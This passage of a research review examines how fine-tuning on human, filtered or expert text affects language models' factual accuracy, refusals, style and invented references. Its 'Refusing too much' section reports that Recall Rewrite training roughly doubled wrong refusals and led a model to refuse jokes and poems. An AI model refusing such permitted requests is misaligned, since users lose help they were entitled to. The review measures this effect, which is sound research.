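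Becker and colleagues object that this measure depends on a claim's wording and position. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, questions the base model directly. A second model, gpt-5-mini, first lists the claims that the human answer relies on, including unstated ones such as the syllable pattern of a haiku. Opinions and inferences from the prompt need no stored knowledge, so they stay. For every other claim, gpt-5-mini writes five questions that shouldn't give the answer away, and the base model answers each of them twice. Then gpt-5-mini marks each answer as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim counts as known if it passes both of these tests:

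- at least two of the five questions have an answer that states the claim;
- at most two of the five questions have an answer that contradicts it.

The first test guards against questions that accidentally hint at their answers. The second partly allows for vague questions with several right answers. Finally, gpt-5-mini deletes the unknown claims and changes as little else as possible.

The dark matter claim fails both tests, with no matching answers and five contradicted questions. A claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 came much closer to passing. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Seven of the ten answers matched the claim, and the other three, each to a different question, named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków and Lublin). Every question therefore had at least one matching answer, but three had a contradicting answer, one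 more than allowed. Recall Rewrite deleted the claim, although nine of the ten answers gave the right year, which was the only information the claim added to the rest of the text.

Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,467 crowd-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations. It deleted 8,199 of the 39,853 claims that needed stored knowledge, or about a fifth. It turned 302 answers into refusals, and the median remaining answer kept 97% of its characters. Some deletions were plainly mistakes. In about 5% of deletions, at least six of the ten answers had matched the claim, and in 19% no answer had contradicted it.

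### Fewer errors and less information

Becker and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen 3 4B on each version of the dataset. They tested the copies on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu, a set of 500 subjects from areas such as computing, finance and geography. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page. The numbers of unsupported claims below are estimates from the other two columns.

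| Training answers | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Unsupported claims (biographies) | Share supported (biographies) | Share supported (WildHalu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| Model's own (*FLAME*) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
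| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed by far the most errors, along with half of the correct information. Comparing the two models on the 248 people both wrote about shows how much of the gain comes from refusing the harder cases. On these people, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 and 8.0, so about 49% of the ordinary model's claims were true, compared with 56% for Recall Rewrite. Of the 20-point gain in the table, then, about 12 points come from writing about easier people and about 8 from writing more accurately.

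A typical refusal was about Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. Results on WildHalu were more mixed, as 8 of the 55 refusals were about subjects on which the ordinary model was mostly right. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct.

UNIT's result is arguably more useful, because it cut unsupported claims by about a third and lost almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT also depends heavily on the refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 refusals instead of 302, the Recall Rewrite model refused 66 biographies, and its share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. It also made only 2,989 supported claims, against UNIT's 5,043. On biographies, asking a model ten times whether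 it knows something brought no clear benefit beyond teaching the model to refuse, although it seems a more direct test than reading the model's word probabilities.

Replacing human answers with the model's own did not help here, although it had helped the much larger Llama 2 model in *FLAME*. A base model's answer contains mistakes as well as knowledge, and a small model makes more mistakes. The method also loses any fact in the human answer that the model knows but leaves out of its own. Evidence Rewrite filters out the mistakes with a fact-check, but correct guesses pass it as easily as facts the model recalls reliably.

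None of these experiments used expert-verified text. Evidence Rewrite comes closest because it checks every claim against a source, but it starts from the model's own draft. The Open Assistant answers came from volunteers and presumably contain errors. Recall Rewrite would usually delete those errors, except any that the base model shared. Some of the improvement may therefore come from deleting false claims, and a developer who started from verified text would not get that part. All the scoring was automatic, and the table leaves out FActScore because that metric counts refusals as fully supported.

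### What a model learns to say when it doesn't know

To test the effect of known claims more directly, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which claims requiring knowledge remained in the answers.

| Known claims among those requiring knowledge | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Share supported (biographies) | Share supported (WildHalu) |
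|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The experiment used a single small model, and the answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter. Still, a half-known training set was about as bad as an entirely unknown one, which suggests that lightly cleaning up expert text may achieve little. Although all three versions of the model were trained on the same number of refusals, one refused 214 biographies and another refused 4.

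An earlier experiment explains the second result. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuning teaches a model one blind guess to use whenever it lacks knowledge. The best blind guess is the distribution of answers *P* that gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples, without regard to the question:

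$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, y_i)$$

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. When new questions were familiar, the trained model favoured the right letter. The less familiar they were, the closer its predictions came to that even split between B and C.

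In an experiment on trivia questions, they also replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", as Gekhman and colleagues did. The model learned to say this mostly when a test question was unfamiliar. In a control run, they gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions. That model also said "I don't know", but no more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones.

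In the same way, a refusal in Becker and colleagues' data teaches something useful only if the other answers stay within what the model knows. Otherwise the training set also contains confident answers to unfamiliar questions, and refusals no longer correspond to what the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues noted that relabelling is easy for short answers but laborious for long ones, because someone has to rewrite each one to leave out only the unfamiliar parts, a step that Recall Rewrite automates.

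They found the same effect in reward models, which score another model's answers during RL. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's biographies, which included correct facts unfamiliar to it. It learned to score unfamiliar claims highly whether or not they were true. They trained another on samples from its own base model, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly wrong, and it didn't make this mistake. After SFT alone, 47% of the facts in the model's biographies were true, compared with 53% after RL with the first reward model and 64% with the second. A fact-checker had correctly labelled the training examples for both reward models.

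### Refusing too much

A model can refuse more often without being better at recognising what it can't answer. UnknownBench tests this with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The figures for answerable questions can be calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

| Type of unanswerable question | Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
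|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Ordinary SFT | 57% | 12% |
| False premise | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concept | Ordinary SFT | 44% | 12% |
| Invented concept | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% |
| Real question with a made-up noun | Ordinary SFT | 51% | 24% |
| Real question with a made-up noun | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the rate of wrong refusals on all three tests. The share of questions the model handled correctly fell by about 2 percentage points on the first test and rose by 3 to 4 on the other two. Most of the change came from the model refusing more often, though it also got slightly better at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it should refuse.

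Some of this comes from faults in the rewriting. In seven cases gpt-5-mini replaced an answer with a refusal even though it had found no unknown claims. One was a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today has eaten pizza. The training set also contained refusals to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!", and the model went on to refuse 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them for jokes, poems and similar requests. Becker and colleagues suggest allowing a refusal only when a claim has been removed, but this would fix only the most obvious cases.

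### Comparison with later training

Commercial models go through further training after SFT, which might solve the problem without filtering. The developers of Olmo 3 7B published a copy of the model after each training stage. Becker and colleagues compared these copies with two models that they trained from the same base model on Open Assistant answers.

| Olmo 3 7B | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Share supported (biographies) | Share supported (WildHalu) |
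|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Official, after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Official, after RL | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Open Assistant, unchanged | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite beat every official training stage with a few thousand edited answers. On biographies, the final official model did better and lost less information. It refused to write about nearly half the people, but its biographies of the rest had about 18 supported claims each, against about 10 for Recall Rewrite. Later training can evidently teach a model when to refuse without making it say less when it answers. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the benefits of filtering and later training add up.

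### The same text in different models

Models know different things, so the same fact-checked text can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on long human-written answers from seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. When they used the whole dataset instead of 10% of it, the share of true claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%, while the share in Qwen 2.5 14B's rose from 41.1% to 49.6%.

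Removing unfamiliar claims from the full dataset then raised Llama's share by 20.4 points and Qwen's by only 4.9. UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims for each model, so the difference can't be due to heavier filtering for Llama. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models find more of the text unfamiliar. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore whether the claims were true, rated both models' biographies as less informative after filtering. Wu and colleagues trained for only three passes, so stopping early had not prevented the harm.

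Whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on how the question is asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. A model may name the club where Oasis played their first gig, yet fail to name the band when given the club. The paper counts a fact as stored if the model can complete it when shown the Wikipedia passage that precedes it, and as recalled if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

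They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them, but frontier models could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. Recall Rewrite relies on immediate answers, so with a strong reasoning model it would delete many facts that the model could have recalled by reasoning. But the tested facts all came from Wikipedia, and frontier models have probably stored fewer of the facts that specialists supply.

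Developers would therefore have to repeat the test for each new base model, but this need not be expensive. Recall Rewrite cost $44 in fees for the whole dataset, or just over a cent per answer, excluding the cost of running the base model. About $30 of that went on splitting answers into claims and writing questions, which could be reused for the next model. Becker and colleagues still consider the method too costly for very large datasets, but the fee would add little to the price of expert-written answers. It would also make sense to keep the deleted sentences, because a later model may be able to recall the facts in them.

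### Teaching the facts first

Filtering deletes the claims that developers most needed to pay experts for, so a model that puts dark matter at 27% will continue to do so. Developers can instead teach the model the facts before fine-tuning, so that the experts' answers no longer go beyond what it has learned. They can do this by continued pre-training, which resumes ordinary next-word training on new documents.

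Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be attached to a model and removed. They first trained a knowledge adapter on many paraphrases of the facts behind each training answer, then froze it and trained a second adapter on the answers. Because the facts were already available, the second adapter only had to learn how to write an answer. For the final model, they removed the knowledge adapter and kept the second one.

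Their training biographies were of people who don't exist. They also made several knowledge adapters that held different facts about the same invented person. With one adapter attached, the target biography of Avery Linwood might give only a birth year, and with another only a birthplace. The skill adapter could get both right only by drawing on whatever knowledge was attached at the time. They compared the result with other ways of training Llama 3 8B:

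| Training | Share supported (biographies) | Claims per biography | Share supported (medical subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on real Wikipedia text | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% |
| SFT on familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% |
| SFT on the model's own answers (*FLAME*) | 30.3% | 18.2 | 67.9% |
| SFT on invented people or subjects | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% |
| Facts first, then SFT, on the same invented data | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% |

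The most accurate model in this comparison was trained on text with no true biographies. The same text produced the least accurate model when Liu and colleagues skipped the first stage. Accuracy depended on whether each answer matched the knowledge available to the model during training. Filtering doesn't always help, since keeping only familiar subjects made the model worse on medicine. Unlike Recall Rewrite, the full method lost little information. Multiplying the averages gives about seven supported claims per biography with either ordinary SFT or the full method, while unsupported claims fell from about 14 with ordinary SFT to about 9 with the full method.

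Liu and colleagues discarded the facts at the end because they were fictitious. A developer with verified facts would want to keep them, and one of the paper's tests suggests that this could work. The researchers trained two new knowledge adapters on conflicting facts about more invented people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The existing skill adapter had not been trained on any of these people. With either knowledge adapter attached, about 95% of the model's answers matched the facts in that adapter.

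Those were short questions about facts that the model had seen in many paraphrases, and writing the facts into the model's main weights is riskier. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training a model on new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the people it had learned about in pre-training, while the new facts took much longer to learn. Mixing old material into the new only partly prevented the damage. The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts might help here too, but they tested it during SFT. Becker and colleagues consider continued pre-training better suited than SFT to adding facts, partly because a model must see a new fact many times to learn it reliably. A single verified answer shows the model a fact once, so an expert's text would need extensive paraphrasing, and someone would have to check that the paraphrases were still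 true.

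## How models pick up an authoritative style

A model may need to see a fact in many different wordings before it can use the fact, but it can learn the tone of an expert's answer without paraphrases, because every answer in the training set has that tone. In three passes through the thousand bridge answers imagined earlier, the model would train on each opening date three times, and on the habit of giving an exact date and naming an official record 3,000 times.

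### Form first, facts later

The loss function explains the order in which the two arrive. Before each word, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score *s* and turns the scores into probabilities. If the target word has probability *p*, a training step pushes up its score in proportion to the gap between *p* and 1:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{target}}} = 1 - p$$

At first the words "according to" and the year may both be improbable, so training pushes both probabilities up strongly. For "according to", the pushes from different answers add up. After a few dozen answers its probability might be 0.99, and the push has shrunk to a hundredth of its maximum. The other answers don't raise the probability of the year, so it stays low until the model has seen that answer several times.

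Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, observed a similar order in mathematics. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on growing numbers of worked solutions to school maths problems and had GPT-4o sort the model's mistakes by type. Improvement in formatting levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Reasoning differs from factual knowledge, but the training examples for both share a form and vary in substance.

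### Models trained on ChatGPT's answers

The best-known demonstration dates from 2023. Several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. To test this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

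Gudibande and colleagues also measured how the style changed as they added training data. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit.

| | LLaMA before training | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
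| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |

The tone was complete by the first measurement. Knowing when to write a list, which depends on the question, took much longer.

Factual accuracy, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 20% to 15% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, and both wrote an overview, a numbered list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but Gudibande and colleagues judged the imitation model's answer completely inaccurate.

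Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match with the reference answer, so a chatty reply could contain the right name and still be marked wrong. But the imitation models also didn't improve on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where wording should matter less.

Narrower training worked better. After fine-tuning on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated to resemble Natural Questions, the larger model scored 27%, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT, and the smaller one scored 22%, closing 36%. Some of this gain could have come from learning to answer in the expected few words. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps far more than more imitation data.

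Later results have narrowed the conclusion that imitation passes on only style. In 2025, several teams, including Ye et al. and Muennighoff et al., fine-tuned stronger base models on long worked solutions, many of them written by reasoning models, and the models became much better at mathematics. In experiments by Vergara-Browne et al., base models solved at most 29.6% of a set of school maths problems, but a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program that short can't contain the ability to do arithmetic, so the base model must have had it already.

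These successes are consistent with the results on Natural Questions. A worked solution includes the reasoning that supports its answer, so a model that imitates it closely has to carry out the steps. But the evidence for an expert's sentence about the Marrowby bridge is in an archive, and a model can imitate the sentence perfectly without that evidence.

### Which words fine-tuning changes

*LIMA* (2023), by Zhou and colleagues, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that later training mainly selects a format for knowledge the model already has. The early evidence for it came from people's preferences. Crowd workers preferred the answers of a model trained on 1,000 examples to those of a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), which describes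 the hypothesis as an open question. Given Gudibande's results, such ratings are weak evidence of what a model knows.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023; a different team from *FLAME*'s) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had a fine-tuned model write an answer. For each word, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice. Over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the words were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of words fell outside the top three. These were mostly words like "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with words of refusal, and they were most common near the start of an answer. In an answer about dogs, for example, the base model would itself have written "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and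 length once it had a suitable opening.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training. Their method, URIAL, puts instructions and three example answers before the question. The examples acknowledge the question, list points in detail and end with a summary. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the fine-tuned versions on ratings of helpfulness, clarity and similar qualities.

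The word counts may understate how much fine-tuning changes an answer. A 200-word answer could contain 10 to 14 changed words, and a single word can decide whether it is true. If the fine-tuned model writes "The exact date is" where the base model would have written "It opened on", the rest of the answer follows from that change, even though the base model might choose the same later words if given the new opening. The comparison also shows only that the facts come from the base model, not that they are right. If the base model gives the wrong year, the fine-tuned model will probably give the same year in a better sentence.

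### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, made the same comparison for two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds a correction to a weight matrix *W* in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, which Ghosh and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 numbers.

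Low-rank fine-tuning mostly changed how the model began its sentences. In one set of runs with Llama 2 7B, the word probabilities diverged from the base model's by an average of 0.48 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. The words that changed were mainly openings and markers of style, such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning produced larger divergences, 1.08 over the first 5% and 0.59 over the rest, and changed words of every kind.

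The low-rank models' quality scores were about the same after training on 1,000 examples as after 52,000 or 326,000. GPT-4 also rated their answers as more factual than those of fully fine-tuned models. A low-rank model trained on 1,000 general examples even beat a fully fine-tuned model trained on 52,000 medical examples on medical questions. However, a language model had generated those medical examples, and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 outscored every model in the study. The result therefore reflects the public datasets of the time more than what a developer could achieve with good expert text.

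The fully fine-tuned models reused phrases from their training answers in the wrong places. When asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one replied "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". The first came from a training answer about Spokane, a city that hosts a large basketball tournament, and the second from an answer that mentioned atoms. Human evaluators linked 87% of a sample of false phrases from fully fine-tuned models to training examples on related ideas, compared with 13.9% for low-rank models. The evaluators relied on judgement, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact source of an error was difficult. But the pattern gives developers a reason to worry about verified text, since a model can repeat a true phrase in a context where it is false.

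The study also tested how much of the damage came from length. The answers in the *LIMA* dataset come largely from online forums where knowledgeable people write at length, and Llama 2 7B learned to do the same. It often began correctly and then invented details to fill out the answer. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers to their essentials and trained a second model on these. Four experts then compared the two models:

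| Experts' finding | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, long version more detailed and better | 11.5% |
| Both accurate, with different information | about 17% |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% |
| Long version invented facts to extend its answer, short version did not | 32.5% |
| Long version wrong about the core facts, short version was not | 18.0% |

In half the comparisons, training on the shorter answers avoided an error. But the evaluators had no category for cases where only the model trained on short answers made an error, and such cases did occur. When asked why Apollo 13 failed, the model trained on long answers correctly named a ruptured oxygen tank, while the model trained on short answers wrote that the spacecraft crashed into the water and left its crew paralysed. The true advantage of short answers is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

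### How much of the change is superficial

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment. They trained only the last layer of a base Llama 2 model to match the word probabilities of Meta's chat version. That layer turns the model's final internal state into scores for the next word. They froze every part of the model that combines information between words, and counted whatever the model gained as restyling.

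| | Base | Last layer only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School maths, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the figures count answers that are both true and informative. Chen and colleagues estimate that restyling recovered an average of 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of the gain in maths. In one example of what restyling missed, the model was given the prices of some pastries. It laid out the steps as neatly as the chat version and got all three subtotals right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

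For expert-verified text, the TruthfulQA result matters more than the dispute over the word "superficial". The 7-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its share of true and informative answers without any change to the layers that process the question. It must already have held many of the right answers, and a different way of choosing words brought them out. A style can therefore make a model more truthful where the model has the knowledge, but it can't supply a date that the model never learned. The training answers often correct a misconception, and doing so may be a style that makes a model more truthful.

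*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* supports the hypothesis with evidence from prompting. Given example answers and rough hints about content, base models gave responses as similar to fine-tuned models' responses as those were to each other. The hints weaken this evidence, though, because choosing what to include is part of what fine-tuning teaches.

The main critics are Raghavendra and colleagues, who call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and another on 1,000 worked maths solutions. The *LIMA* model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths model 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the *LIMA* model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths model's in 0.24%. If fine-tuning taught only a general format, the choice of examples should have mattered much less. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that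 the hypothesis requires only that a small amount of information bring a model to high performance, not that a handful of examples bring it to its best. They also see no reason to limit "superficial" to the last layer, as Chen and colleagues do, since other methods reach higher scores with shorter programs.

Both sides can be right, because a worked maths solution is short but still teaches more than tone. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) add a reason not to judge a layer's importance to a model's ability by how much fine-tuning changes it. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they compared base and fine-tuned versions of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the largest changes in the final layers, close to the choice of words. In Olmo 2 32B, the two versions' internal representations had a similarity above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and about 0.94 at the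 last. But when they trained only the middle layers with a low-rank method, accuracy on school maths reached 37.5%, about ten points higher than when they trained every layer.

### Models trained on scientific papers

None of these experiments used scholarly text, which is closer to what experts would write and check. The nearest available test is SciFactCheck, a benchmark Abu Ahmad and colleagues built for their 2026 comparison of scientific and general-purpose models. It covers 500 concepts in each of five fields. The concepts come from survey papers with more than 100 citations in four of the fields, and from an encyclopedia of philosophy in the humanities. Each of 18 models wrote a paragraph on every concept and then, when prompted again, a list of references.

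Seven of the models were scientific versions of general-purpose models in the set, so each could be compared with its general-purpose counterpart. Besides checking the claims, Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They used a program to rate how assertive each sentence sounds, from 1 to 6. They also calculated the average log-probability that the model gave to its own words, which the table below converts to a typical probability per word. The share of supported claims includes a penalty for very short answers.

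| Scientific model (general-purpose partner) | Claims supported | Assertiveness of wording | Typical probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B (Llama 3.1) | 65.0% → 62.8% | 4.79 → 4.79 | 70% → 69% |
| SciLitLLM 7B (Qwen 2.5) | 65.2% → 59.8% | 4.78 → 4.75 | 89% → 84% |
| SciLitLLM 14B (Qwen 2.5) | 66.7% → 60.4% | 4.81 → 4.79 | 89% → 90% |
| S1-Base 8B (Qwen 3) | 67.1% → 60.5% | 4.85 → 4.91 | 91% → 87% |
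| S1-Base 32B (Qwen 3) | 66.0% → 60.8% | 4.83 → 4.85 | 86% → 90% |
| SciTulu 7B (Tulu 2) | 62.7% → 63.2% | 4.77 → 4.82 | 85% → 80% |
| SciTulu 70B (Tulu 2) | 65.6% → 65.5% | 4.79 → 4.80 | 81% → 84% |

As a group, the scientific models also gave their own words lower probabilities, despite their more assertive wording. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific fine-tuning teaches the conventions of confident scientific prose without the rigour behind them. Across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, assertive wording had almost no correlation with any measure of accuracy.

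The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. Only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B, show both more assertive wording and lower internal confidence. Three scientific models were more confident internally than their partners, and both versions of SciLitLLM wrote less assertively. The group averages also include two Llama 2 chat models that have no scientific partner and gave their words unusually high probabilities.

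Some of the differences are tiny. The two groups' median scores for assertiveness were 4.84 and 4.87 on the six-point scale. With 2,500 paragraphs per model, even a gap this small is statistically significant. For supported claims, the groups differed by 0.15 standard deviations, so a random paragraph from a general-purpose model would score higher than one from a scientific model about 54% of the time. Every model averaged between 4.7 and 5 for assertiveness, perhaps because the prompt asked for a paragraph made up only of factual claims. With so little variation, a correlation between assertiveness and accuracy would have been hard to find even if one existed.

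Training recipes differed too. SciLitLLM and S1-Base had continued pre-training on textbooks or papers before fine-tuning, and they lost five to seven points of accuracy. SciTulu was only fine-tuned, on scientific tasks mixed with general instructions, and its accuracy hardly changed. The extra pre-training may have done the harm, rather than training to answer like a scientist, but four model families are too few to separate the effect of the recipe from that of the other differences. S1-Base 32B also made more claims, about 30 per paragraph instead of 25. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 18 supported claims instead of 16 and 12 unsupported ones instead of 8, much like the extra detail in the biographies from *FLAME*.

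The largest doubt concerns the fact-checking. In a pilot study, two people with degrees in each field judged 958 claims from two general-purpose models. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic check against survey papers scored 0.05 against the human judgements. A second check, based on web searches, scored 0.27, though the judges had read the same search results. For humanities claims, this second check drew more evidence from Facebook than from any other website. The judges agreed with each other only at 0.30 on whether claims were true, ranging from 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in the humanities.

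That second check covered only three of the pairs. SciLitLLM 7B scored lower than its partner, SciTulu 70B scored slightly lower, and OpenScholar scored higher. The study therefore gives no sign that training on scholarly text makes a model more accurate, but it can't establish how much harm such training does.

### Real references and invented ones

References show the difference between form and fact more clearly than tone does, because the cited publication either exists or doesn't. Every reference has the same parts in the same order: surnames, initials, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers. A model therefore learns to format a reference correctly long before it can recall the right one.

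When asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, the model that Ghosh and colleagues trained on long *LIMA* answers produced a dated list that included "On the Quantum Theory of the Silver Atom", supposedly from 1939. It also credited Einstein with papers on the zinc atom and the tritium atom.

To measure this, Abu Ahmad and colleagues looked up each reference in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and counted it as real if the title closely matched a registered one. If a model gives *n* references and *v* of them are real, its score for that concept combines the share that are real with progress toward a target of five:

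$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{v}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{v}{5},\, 1\right)$$

A list of ten references, four of them real, scores 0.53, and a list of two real references scores 0.57. Inventing references and giving too few both lower the score.

All seven scientific models scored lower than their partners:

| Scientific model | Score, partner → scientific | References per concept, partner → scientific |
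|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.40 → 0.33 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.25 → 0.21 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.32 → 0.28 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| S1-Base 8B | 0.27 → 0.16 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 7.7 → 5.7 |
| SciTulu 7B | 0.06 → 0.01 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.30 → 0.18 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

This is the most consistent result in the study, and it shows that training on text full of real references didn't make these models better at supplying them. It doesn't show that scientific training leads models to invent more references, because every scientific model also gave fewer of them, which can lower the score even if the same share are real. SciTulu 7B hardly cited at all and often repeated the two sample references in the prompt. S1-Base 32B gave no usable references for 304 of the 2,500 concepts, compared with 3 for its partner. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the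 web before it answers, had the highest score, 0.45.

Annotators checked 115 of the references by hand, taken from SciTulu 7B and Llama 3.1 8B output on ten concepts chosen for unusually high or low scores. About 30% were real publications, and 25 of the 115 were both real and relevant to the concept. The automatic lookup agreed with the annotators 90% of the time, which makes it much more reliable than the automatic checks of scientific claims. However, it doesn't test whether a publication supports the paragraph. Only six references included a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier. Five of these DOIs did not exist, and the sixth belonged to a different publication.

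## What fine-tuning does to a model's confidence

An invented reference does less harm if the model's output marks it as a guess. Readers can rely on such labels only if the model is well calibrated, and most studies find that later training makes calibration worse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes only part of this decline, and with suitable targets it can reverse much of it. But expert-verified text doesn't supply those targets on its own, because it records the expert's confidence rather than the model's.

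### Two scores for calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

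Here *N* is the number of answers and |*B*_m| is the number in bin *m*. The Brier score skips the bins. It takes the confidence *f* in each answer and the outcome *o* (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and averages the squared differences:

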